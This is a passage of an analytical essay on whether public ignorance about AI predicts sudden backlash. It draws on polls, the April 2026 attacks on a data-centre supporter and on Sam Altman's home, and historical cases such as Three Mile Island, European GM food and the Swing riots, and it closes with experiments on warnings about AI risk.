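Not knowing the terms of a contract contributed to people's opposition in this conflict. Publishing the contract would have given them that information, which a public course on the future of AI would not have done. Some industry leaders were also poorly informed about public opinion. Executives at several leading AI laboratories told Axios they were surprised that the public disliked AI, and the head of a company that sells an AI email assistant said, "We don't really see that." Executives who don't know about this dislike are unlikely to offer better terms until a project is already in trouble.

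### Anger, knowledge and disappointed expectations

Anger about AI goes well beyond data centres. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* cites a Gallup finding that the share rose from 22% to 31% among Generation Z (teenagers and the youngest adults).

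The Rutgers researchers also gave people 12 statements about AI and asked which were accurate. The average score was 48%, about the same as random guessing. Daily users scored hardly any better, at 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics, and they were about as likely to be worried as everyone else. The public does know little about AI, but this doesn't explain why anger rose. Ignorance could account for the increase only if people had become more ignorant since 2024, which is unlikely because the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%.

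Losses, or the fear of them, are a more plausible cause of upheaval. The political scientist Ted Gurr argued in 1970 that people rebel less because of how poor they are than because of relative deprivation, the gap between what they think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. James Davies had made the related argument in 1962 that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp reversal, because people's expectations keep rising after their circumstances have stopped improving. This became known as the J-curve because the long climb and sudden drop look like an upside-down J on a graph.

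Suppose a paralegal called Leah earned $40,000 eight years ago and has had a 5% rise every year since, so she now earns about $59,100 and expects about $62,050 next year. Her firm then buys an AI system that does half her work, and the firm cuts her pay by 10% to about $53,200, roughly $8,900 less than she expected. A colleague who has earned $53,200 for years has no such gap. Davies would expect Leah to be angrier than the colleague.

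The theory partly supports premise 3. If Leah had known two years earlier what AI would do to her job, she might have lowered her expectations, and the cut would have shocked her less. In that case, ignorance would have made her reaction stronger. But Gurr was writing about what people feel they deserve, not what they predict. Leah could have seen the cut coming and been no more willing to accept it.

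AI companies may also have raised expectations. They have promised cures and abundance, but so far many people have seen threats to jobs and new data centres. People who believed the promises would be more disappointed than those who never heard them.

Relative deprivation is easier to find after a revolt than before one, because almost everyone feels entitled to something they haven't got. Davies also mainly studied revolutions that had happened, so it is hard to say how often people quietly put up with a sharp reversal. Snyder and Tilly's finding about discontent and violence in France also counts against Gurr's theory.

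### Automation and populist votes

Most people harmed by automation don't revolt, but they may vote differently. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) cites four studies that link exposure to automation with support for the radical right. Three of them appeared in 2022 or earlier, so they concern older technology such as industrial robots and office software. The voters in those three studies cannot have been reacting to a sudden discovery about advanced AI or to extinction risk. If automation affected their votes, it did so by threatening their jobs, wages or standing.

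The effects of automation are hard to separate from those of other changes affecting the same workers. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, points out that the technology arrived over the same 40 years in which import competition increased and finance grew. Automation also seems to help right-wing populists, even in countries with generous benefits. This is puzzling because workers who lose income might be expected to support the left, which offers more redistribution than many of these populists do.

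Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, thinks part of the answer is that work provides more than money. With support from DeepMind, he surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. A third valued the work itself, 23% the company of other people, and 17% the status. The shares were similar for rich and poor workers, and for office and manual workers.

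He also asked people how much guaranteed income it would take for them to leave their job. Most would leave if they could keep their full salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. So replacing every lost wage would still leave some people with a grievance.

In the survey's questions on politics, people who worked mainly for money had the most negative view of AI's political effects to begin with and were the most eager to dismantle existing institutions. But expecting AI to damage jobs in one's own industry was associated with a steeper rise in political pessimism among the other groups. People in those groups who expected such damage were also more inclined to call the system "rigged". This fits the argument that the public would become more hostile if it suddenly came to expect a lot from AI. It doesn't prove the argument, because Jacobs compared different people at one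 time, and a gloomy person may expect the worst from both AI and politicians.

Parties have so far shown little interest in these workers' fears about AI. Chueri and Törnberg analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to identify the speeches about AI and work and to classify what the speakers wanted to do.

| Response to AI's effects on work | Share of mentions |
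|---|---|
| Support adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict AI | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate those who lose out | 2.3% |

Politicians mentioned adoption and investment 24 times as often as compensation. The radical left supported restrictions most clearly. Radical right parties, which automation seems to have helped, mostly sided with business in favour of adoption. Speeches about AI and work made up less than 1% of the total even in 2026.

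One possible reason is that radical-right parties can win the votes of threatened workers without mentioning AI, by blaming immigration or a corrupt elite. A backlash against AI could then appear in election results as a backlash against something else. Voters could also make the opposite mistake, as Leicht expects, and blame AI for lay-offs that had other causes.

### The attacks of April 2026

On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a councillor who had backed a data centre in his district. Neither he nor his son was hurt. A note outside the front door read "No Data Centers". CBS News reported that police considered the shooting a targeted attack but had not identified a suspect. The note shows what the attacker opposed but not why. Someone who feared human extinction could have written it, and so could someone angry about electricity bills.

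Four days later, at about 4 a.m., a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), the 20-year-old suspect had travelled from Texas to kill Altman. Prosecutors say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for the killing of AI executives and investors and for others to join him. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and is presumed innocent.

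If the allegations are true, he seems to have moved from worry to violence over a period when he was already well aware of AI's risk, rather than panicking when he first learned of it. Court papers quoted by Fortune (2026) show that he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". Sun reports that he had joined a PauseAI online chat group and published a post about the danger. His lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against it.

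He evidently cared intensely about the danger, but he may have misjudged the evidence. If he was certain that extinction was coming, he was far more certain than Hinton, who puts the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

His mental health may explain more than his opinions do. At a hearing in July, his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Prosecutors have reason to stress his politics and the defence his illness, but both explanations could be true, since an illness could make a person act on a belief that others hold peacefully.

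Many others hold it peacefully. If only 1% of America's roughly 260 million adults firmly believed that AI was about to kill everyone, that would be 2.6 million people. If ten of them attacked someone in a year, that would be one in 260,000. So strong belief in the danger could be common among attackers and still be almost useless for identifying them. Their language is no better a guide, since Coxon used nearly the same words in a peaceful resignation five months after the suspect wrote that AI executives were "gambling with your future".

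A shooting also took place near Altman's home two days after the firebombing. Two people, aged 23 and 25, are accused, but their motive is unknown, so the shooting should not count as an attack over AI without further evidence. That leaves two attacks in one week, apparently by separate people, one of whom had not been identified when the attack was reported. These attacks do not meet the standard for violence on the scale of outcomes, which is repeated attacks by groups in different places.

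Neither attack changed what its target was doing. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reported that Gibson still supported the project, and Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* called such violence "completely ineffectual". But threats could have more effect on people with less protection. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security and extremism, discusses a researcher's suggestion that attackers may turn to local officials, who are easy to find and make the decisions that bring AI into their towns, as technology executives strengthen their security. Even without being threatened, a part-time councillor who has read about Gibson might vote against a data centre or decide not to stand again.

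### How many people accept political violence

The main surveys of Americans' views on political violence cover it in general and have no questions about AI. YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) polled 1,115 adults about two weeks after the attack on Altman's home. Of these, 84% said it was never justified for politicians to call for violence against their political enemies, 5% said it sometimes was, and 11% were unsure.

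The Harvard Youth Poll (2025) found that 39% of young Americans accepted political violence in at least one of the situations it described, but most of that group accepted it in only one or two. Among all respondents, 28% accepted it when the government violates individual rights. Someone thinking of the American Revolution could agree with that and still be horrified by a petrol bomb. Acceptance was tied more closely to emotional and economic strain than to political identity, as a theory based on grievance would predict.

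Short survey questions probably exaggerate support for violence. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (Ohio State's IDEA, 2025) describes a survey that used AI to ask people follow-up questions about their answers and found far less support than recent polls had. If only 5% of respondents say they support violence, a large part of that group can be people who clicked answers at random to finish quickly, even if just 3% of the sample did so.

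Even 5% of American adults would be 13 million people, and only a tiny number have attacked anyone over AI. Changes in these polls may therefore be of little help in judging the risk of another attack. They are more useful for predicting how the public would react to one. Because so few people are willing to defend political violence, an attack in the name of AI safety would probably lose the cause more supporters than it gained.

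### Politicians and organisers

Isolated attackers cannot produce a mass movement. *Artificial Debates* expects one to come from an opportunistic politician rather than from spontaneous crowds, and argues that its demands would be radical. It argues that a promise to stop AI from taking people's jobs wins support more easily than a well-designed retraining programme, and that social media has weakened the elites who used to condemn such slogans.

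The post also argues that voters who would oppose AI already exist. It cites a British survey that sorted people into groups by their attitudes to AI. Two of these groups, "Alarmed Populists" and "Disengaged Traditionalists", make up 45% of the population. Among the Disengaged Traditionalists, 83% are concerned about AI, although only 31% have ever used it. Even the group most favourable to AI is almost evenly split between excitement and concern, and its members are unlikely to attend a meeting to defend a data centre.

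People who have never used AI may see no drawbacks in a ban, so ignorance could help an organiser win support for one. But any sudden change would come from a politician's decision to campaign on AI, which could happen in a year with no important news about the technology.

The parliamentary speeches suggest that few parties have yet taken the opportunity, and the obvious candidates on the radical right have mostly taken the opposite position. This could mean that the post overrates the demand, or that no party represents a large group of voters, in which case the first party to change its position might gain a lot. Jedlička adds that such a movement would face organised opposition. Employees of AI companies, suppliers and others whose income depends on the technology could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and people who had lost their jobs or independence might come to define themselves against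 it. He thinks this is more likely where governments do nothing to share the gains or protect people's roles.

Like Leicht, Sun expects politicians to use AI mainly as a new argument for what they already wanted. For the Pentagon, for example, AI is a reason to take more control of private technology. Sun also says that people who care a lot about AI no longer tend to know a lot about it. If so, educating an organiser's supporters might not make them leave.

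Organisers can also make violence less likely. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, Sun compares AI with twentieth-century factory automation. Unions gave factory workers a way to negotiate, and Sun fears that anger about AI will escalate without something similar. Unions have already bargained over AI in the creative industries. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the workers harmed by earlier machines were.

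Data-centre campaigns seem to give some influence to residents who have none over national AI policy. They can attend a hearing, collect signatures and sometimes win. Some liberal activists said they had worked productively with neighbours who voted for Trump for the first time in years. Abrams (2026) notes in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that many of Gibson's constituents in Indianapolis objected to the data centre, but only one person is thought to have turned to violence.

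Groups that campaign against advanced AI can set limits too. After the attack on Altman's home, the protest group Stop AI said the suspect had once joined its online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting when told it would, according to Fortune (2026). The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it evidently didn't change his mind. The group had also struggled internally to keep to non-violence. One of its co-founders disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader during a dispute in which he had reportedly suggested giving up non-violence.

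Angry people will only stick with a peaceful campaign if they believe it might win. The projects blocked in early 2026 gave opponents of data centres good reason to believe they could. But Gradient Flow describes a small township that voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for a data centre, after which the developer sued. The residents knew all they needed to about the project and had won the vote, but the township eventually settled because it could not keep fighting a much richer opponent.

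## What earlier technologies show about sudden public reversals

If a poorly informed public tends to react abruptly, the same pattern should appear with older technologies. Nuclear power, genetically modified food and the threshing machine all provoked sharp public reactions, as did COVID-19, which isn't a technology but often comes up in arguments about AI. These cases can be compared by how much people knew beforehand, how suddenly they reacted, and what form the reaction took.

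### Nuclear power

In 1976, 48% of Americans favoured building more nuclear power plants and 31% opposed it, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. Many didn't know the simplest facts about how nuclear fission produces electricity. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident did no apparent damage to anyone's health, but local people had to evacuate and almost the whole country heard about it. If premise 3 is right, a public that knew so little should have reacted strongly to such a prominent event.

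Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports on Harris polls that had for years asked Americans whether they favoured building more nuclear plants. Supporters led opponents by 26 points before the 1979 accident and by one point just after it. As the accident left the headlines, the lead recovered to 19 points by August. It shrank again in the autumn, when an official commission published its report, and opponents outnumbered supporters twice in October and November. By January 1980, supporters were ahead by 12 points.

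A lead shrinks by two points whenever one person in a hundred changes sides. The first drop therefore suggests that about 12 or 13 people in a hundred switched within weeks, and the January figure suggests that about seven had still not switched back. On the scale of outcomes, even a shift in opinion requires a lasting change of ten points, so the change after Three Mile Island, the best-known nuclear accident in American history, fell slightly short.

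Some of the turn against nuclear power came before the Three Mile Island accident. Supporters had outnumbered opponents by three to one a few years earlier, but by October 1978 the ratio was only two to one. That month, Harris also found for the first time that a clear majority, 56% to 35%, opposed a nuclear plant in their own community. When CBS News and the New York Times repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers had hardly changed. Gallup connects a sharp rise in opposition to local plants between 1976 and 1986 with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but polls that far apart can't show how much of the rise came before either accident.

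When asked directly, 42% of Americans said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it had made no difference. The 42% must have included many people who were already opposed, since far fewer changed sides. The share who thought nuclear plants were "not so safe" rose by only two points between October 1978 and the week after the accident.

*Resources* suggests that people interpreted the accident according to what they already believed. Supporters could say the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while opponents could say only luck had prevented a catastrophe. The accident also taught Americans a lot about nuclear power quickly, and most of those who took a side still accepted nuclear power. People could interpret an AI incident that stopped short of disaster in the same two ways.

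Accounts conflict over whether Chernobyl turned Americans against nuclear power. The American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* says that Americans were ambivalent after Three Mile Island, and that a large majority turned against nuclear power after the far worse Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union in April 1986. But the sociologist Eugene Rosa, who analysed 26 years of polls, told IEEE Spectrum for its article *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s and that Chernobyl had little effect. He found that much of the change coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe.

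Rosa's account seems more likely for the United States. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* reports that support dipped slightly after Chernobyl and was higher by the autumn. In 1989, three years after the accident, 55% of Americans still supported using nuclear energy, judging by figures in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. Ten years later support had fallen to 45%, with no comparable accident in between.

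In January 1980, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants still outnumbered opponents by 12 points, a lead 14 points smaller than before the accident. By March 1999, 60% opposed building more and 26% favoured it, a further shift of 46 points. The two polls may not have used identical wording, but the difference is too large for wording alone to explain. Most of the reversal that people associate with the accident took place over the following years.

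Public opposition to nuclear energy didn't last either. Bisconti Research (2026) found that 77% of Americans favoured nuclear energy and 23% opposed it. Only 30% were strongly in favour, though, and much of the support may be as weakly held as it was in 1978.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

In the late 1990s, Europeans turned against genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from crops whose genes scientists have altered, for instance to help them resist insects. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) compared surveys from 1996 and 1999, the second of which covered 16,082 people. It counted people as opponents if they found GM food useless, risky and morally unacceptable and didn't want to encourage it. Supporters found it useful and morally acceptable and wanted to encourage it, whether or not they thought it risky.

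Opponents rose from 39% to 53% of what Gaskell calls the "decided public", the people whose answers fitted one of these patterns. The rest, about half of the sample, gave mixed or incomplete answers. As a share of everyone, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. So the European revolt consisted largely of people who stopped supporting GM food without becoming outright opponents.

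Even that may overstate the change. Support for genetically engineered medicines also fell, from 59% of all respondents to 43%, though hardly anyone opposed them. Mixed and missing answers evidently became more common in 1999 for other uses of biotechnology too, which would have reduced support for GM food regardless of what people thought of it. But opponents of GM food did come to outnumber supporters, and nothing similar happened with medicines.

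Europeans knew little about genetics. In surveys around 2000, most wrongly agreed that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified ones do. Most Americans and Canadians made the same mistake, although they seemed to know more than Europeans about the science of biotechnology overall. Gaskell puts more weight on BSE (mad cow disease) and other food scares, which had made people nervous about what they ate. American companies were also exporting GM products to Europe before its governments had agreed how to regulate them. Shoppers saw no benefit to themselves, and without labels they couldn't avoid the products.

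Then a small British supermarket chain, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would sell nothing with GM ingredients. Larger chains followed, mainly to avoid losing customers, not because they thought the food was unsafe. In Gaskell's discussion groups, people took this as confirmation that it was unsafe: "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us." As with the secrecy agreements over data centres, part of the shock was the feeling that someone had hidden the facts. Telling people about GM food earlier might have prevented that feeling without making them want to eat it.

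Governments responded with a de facto moratorium, in which they stopped approving new GM products without a law banning approvals. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* dates it to 1999, while Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* implies that it began a year earlier. Five of the EU's 15 member states opposed rules that would have let approvals resume. In May 2003, the United States challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (Jasanoff 2008, *Trading Uncertainties*). By then, Europeans had become more optimistic about biotechnology again, according to the US National Science Board, but the moratorium was still in place.

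The halt was drastic for companies that sold GM seed, but it resulted from shopping decisions and ordinary government caution. Reactions also varied greatly between countries. In Greece, after a national campaign and supermarket boycotts, 81% of people who had made up their minds opposed GM food in 1999, compared with 25% in the Netherlands.

### Knowledge within a country and between countries

The more strongly Americans oppose GM food, the less they tend to know about science and the more they think they know about GM food. In a study of 501 American adults, participants answered 15 true-or-false science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. The most extreme opponents scored about eight points lower than people with no opposition, on a scale from −45 to 45, but rated their own understanding of GM food about 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. The difference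 in science scores is modest, so many strong opponents must have known more than many supporters.

But comparing whole populations gives no such clear result. In *The "Trust Gap" Hypothesis*, Priest, Bonfadelli and Rusanen (2003) found that knowledge and education were only weakly linked to support for biotechnology in surveys from Europe and the United States. They looked to people's trust in the organisations involved for a better explanation. In 1999, Denmark and Sweden, which were rich and had well-schooled populations, were among the European countries most hostile to biotechnology, while Portugal and Spain were among the most supportive.

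Both patterns can be true because they compare different things. The invented figures below describe two countries where knowledge makes people less likely to oppose a new food.

| | Well informed | Opposition among the well informed | Opposition among the rest | Total opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| Country B | 40% | 20% | 30% | 26% |

In each country, opposition is ten points lower among the well informed. Yet Country A has twice as many well-informed people as Country B and twice as much opposition, because something else makes all its citizens more hostile. In Europe, that could have been the memory of BSE, or less confidence in regulators than Americans had. Teaching everyone in Country A about genetics would reduce opposition by at most two points, from 52% to 50%. If the government regained people's trust, opposition might fall much further.

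Larger comparisons suggest that the pattern within countries is common but weak. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues) combined 193 national surveys and found a small positive link between knowing scientific facts and having a favourable attitude to science. The link varied little between cultures but a lot between technologies. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive link in all but one of 144 countries.

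AI may be one of the technologies for which more knowledge goes with more worry, since high scorers on the Future of Life Institute's quiz were the most worried about extinction. This may be because people who read about AI soon find warnings from the people who build it, whereas people who read about GM food mostly find reassurance, since most scientists think it is as safe as other food.

Party loyalty can also weaken the effect of knowledge on opinion. When researchers asked Americans the same 15 science questions in a survey about climate change, they found no clear link between people's scores and whether they rejected the scientific consensus. Unlike GM food, climate change divides Americans by party. As Democrats and Republicans move apart on AI, a voter's knowledge may come to matter less than their party.

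### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm labourers used to spend much of the winter threshing (beating grain loose from its husks), which earned them up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought more of them after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. When riots broke out in Kent in August 1830, many labourers had had years to learn what the machines did to their pay.

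The Swing riots, named after the fictitious leader Captain Swing, were the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The army eventually restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one.

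That comparison alone could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay soil itself gives people no reason to riot, and parishes with a lot of it had been about as peaceful as others before 1830. If the clay parishes were calmer in 1830, the likely reason was that they had fewer machines.

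A parish with only heavy soil had, on average, 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each extra machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 / 0.034), with a 95% confidence interval from about three to nearly ten.

The figure is probably too high for a single machine, because most machines were missing from the records. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those, about 11%, had advertised one. If the records include 11% of machines everywhere, each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, and the effect of one machine would be nearer to 0.7 riots. That is still more than twice the average of 0.31 riots per parish over the whole period.

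The machines, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium all contributed to the riots. Parishes near the first riot saw more unrest than distant ones, so people were probably also copying their neighbours. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the riots to the way a wildfire starts.

Other ways of earning a living made a large difference. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as elsewhere. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because they could not use the soil test on the smaller groups of parishes. Labourers near the towns presumably understood the machines as well as labourers elsewhere did, so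 knowledge is unlikely to explain why they rioted less.

The riots were sudden even though the technology was familiar, so ignorance does not easily explain them. In a post for LSE, Caprettini and Voth suggest that modern societies consider welfare support and alternative jobs instead of slowing technology down. If they are right, a government worried about unrest over AI would do more good by helping people who lose work than by explaining to them how AI works.

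### COVID-19 in early 2020

In January 2020, few people in Europe or America paid much attention to a new virus in Wuhan, China. By the end of March, governments across most of Europe and much of the United States had closed schools and told people to stay at home. Britain's lockdown began on 23 March, twelve days after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. Concern and behaviour had changed in weeks, and under the LessWrong version of the upheaval argument, they would change in the same way over AI.

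Growth that quick can surprise even people who follow the news. If infections double every three days, they multiply by 1,024 in a month. Someone who correctly judged the figures to be small at the start of the month would still have been badly prepared for the end of it. AI capabilities that doubled every four months would take more than three years to grow as much.

At first, shoppers emptied the shelves of toilet paper, but many people also began staying home before any law required it, and most obeyed the rules when they came. Protests against the restrictions started later, and far fewer people joined them than stayed home.

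Emergency orders that closed much of the economy within weeks were an upheaval. But governments imposed it and the public largely accepted it, so premise 5 was only partly borne out. Institutions came under enormous strain, but in many countries people looked to them for instructions rather than turning against them.

People could also protect themselves by following instructions, since staying at home made them less likely to catch the virus that week. Someone who becomes frightened of extinction from AI has no similar way to protect themselves, and may be more likely to give up or look for someone to blame.

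### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | What people knew beforehand | How sudden | Main form of the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US, 1979 | Many knew very little | Weeks, with a partial recovery within months | Changed answers to pollsters |
| GM food in Europe, 1996–1999 | Most knew little about genes | Up to three years | Supermarkets withdrew products and governments halted approvals |
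| Swing riots, 1830–1832 | Labourers knew what the machines did to their pay | Weeks, after decades of gradual adoption | Arson, machine breaking and attacks on authorities |
| COVID-19, early 2020 | Most had paid little attention | Weeks | Compliance with emergency rules |

The people who best understood what threatened them reacted most violently. In the other three cases, people knew little beforehand, and the reactions were a brief jump in the polls, a change in shopping and mass obedience. Four cases spread over two centuries can't establish a rule, but the form of each reaction seems to have depended more on what people stood to lose and what they could do about it than on how much they understood.

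AI differs from all four in how easily people can refuse it. Europeans could avoid GM food by buying something else, and American electricity didn't have to come from nuclear plants. Many people already rely on AI at work, so a boycott would be harder for them. That could make a reversal less likely, or it could mean that people who want one can pursue it only through politics.

The labourers of 1830 could see the machine that was taking their work and knew which farmer owned it, whereas an accountant whose firm stops hiring may never learn whether AI was the reason. Data centres are easier to see than AI's effect on hiring, which may partly explain why Americans have acted against them more than against AI itself. The labourers could turn to England's early welfare system, the Poor Laws, but it was under growing strain. Few of them could vote, but most Americans and Britons at risk from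 AI today can.

The nuclear power and GM food industries reassured a worried public, and most of the warnings came from outside critics. With AI, some of the loudest warnings come from the companies themselves, so an accident at one of them would be harder to dismiss as a freak event. After Three Mile Island, between 50% and 75% of Americans, depending on how pollsters phrased the question, rejected the idea that the accident was a freak event, even though the nuclear industry had not predicted disaster in the years before.

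The technology in the older cases also changed little. Nuclear plants worked much the same way in 1980 as in 1978, so Americans had time to calm down and reconsider. If AI keeps improving quickly, the next incident may involve a more capable system and happen before the alarm over the last one has faded.

### The problem of choosing famous reversals

People remember these four cases because the public reacted dramatically, which makes them a poor sample. The public usually knows little about new technologies. Suppose it knew little about 90 out of 100, and that one in ten suffered a sudden reversal whether or not people understood it. Nine of the ten reversals would involve poorly understood technologies. A historian who studied only those ten might conclude that ignorance caused the reversals, although in this example it made no difference.

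The same mistake can also hide a real cause. Of the parishes that Caprettini and Voth studied, roughly 510 had a recorded threshing machine, and about 134 of those had a riot. Of the 9,160 or so without one, about 1,250 had a riot. A riot was therefore nearly twice as likely where there was a recorded machine. Someone who looked only at the parishes with riots might still decide that the machines hardly mattered, because about nine in ten of those parishes had no recorded machine. Caprettini and Voth could see the difference only because they also counted the parishes without riots.

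To test premise 3 fairly, researchers would list technologies before anyone knew how the public would receive them, record how well people understood each one, and then count the reversals. No such list covers the cases here, but the European surveys allow a comparison between two uses of genetic modification. In 1999, opponents of GM food outnumbered its supporters, yet the same public supported using genetically modified bacteria to make medicines such as insulin, by about seven to one among those with a settled view. Europeans' poor knowledge of genetics can't explain that difference by itself, because it applied to both uses.

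## Whether warning the public early calms or inflames it

If people are likely to overreact because advanced AI will take them by surprise, telling them about it early should help. Developers can do this by releasing AI systems gradually, so that people learn from using them. Governments, scientists and campaigners can also warn people about systems that don't exist yet. In experiments, such warnings have usually made people a little more worried about AI, and have had smaller or mixed effects on the policies they support and the action they take. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who have been warned react more calmly when bad news arrives later.

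### Gradual release as preparation

In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse. Four years later, it argued that releasing AI could make the world safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand AI, try it for themselves, adapt the economy and write regulations. OpenAI kept this policy, which it calls iterative deployment, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), but added that it might limit some future systems to trusted users, in which case the public would learn little from them.

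Frequent releases make each surprise smaller. If capabilities double every four months, as in McGuire's estimates, a company that releases one model a year gives the public an eightfold jump each time, while one that releases every two months gives it jumps of about 1.4-fold. The total change over the year is the same, but schools and offices have six chances to adjust to it.

Using AI doesn't seem to alarm people. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Those who tried generative AI felt no more at risk from it than those who didn't, and they viewed it more favourably, although they were also more supportive of progressive social policy. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 people in the United States and found that 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about it taking jobs, compared with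 70% of those who didn't use it at all. Some of that gap may exist because enthusiasts take up new technology first.

However, people can feel calm about AI without being ready for it. Using a chatbot teaches them what it can do, but not what its successors will do. After nearly four years of public releases, Americans largely agreed with Anthropic's staff about what AI could already do, but expected far less from it by 2030 than the staff did. Gradual release may keep people up to date without preparing them for what comes next. If a later system behaved very differently, years of good experience could make the surprise worse.

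### What warnings achieve in other fields

Forewarning can work well when people also learn what to do. In a 1964 study by Egbert and colleagues of 97 abdominal surgery patients, doctors told some of them how much pain to expect after the operation and showed them how to relieve it. Those patients needed about half as much pain medication as the others, and their surgeons sent them home 2.7 days earlier. The study can't separate the effects of the warning and the advice.

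Frightening people doesn't usually backfire either. Tannenbaum and colleagues, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions or behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The messages worked better when they included something people could do, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. But many of the messages were about health, where people can often reduce a risk on their own, for example by quitting smoking, whereas no individual can make AI safe alone.

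Repeated false alarms cause harm. Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied American tornado warnings and found that tornadoes killed more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. A wrong prediction of an AI disaster within two years could likewise make the next warning less effective. Even a forecaster who puts the chance of disaster at 10% will seem wrong to many people if no disaster happens, although the forecast treated that as the most likely result.

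### Experiments with warnings about AI

Reading a few headlines can slightly raise people's fear of catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which some critics of extinction warnings had feared would happen.

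Longer reading can change broader opinions. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about AI's dangers (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. Their answers were about 147,000 times more likely if the reading had an effect than if it had none. This is strong evidence of a change, but it doesn't measure the change's size. The readers also had less faith in safety testing, but the researchers asked about this differently before and after the reading, which could explain part of the change. It was unclear whether the articles made people more worried about losing control of AI.

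The best direct support for premise 3 comes from a small and unusual audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and answered questions and counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

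| How much they had heard before | People | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
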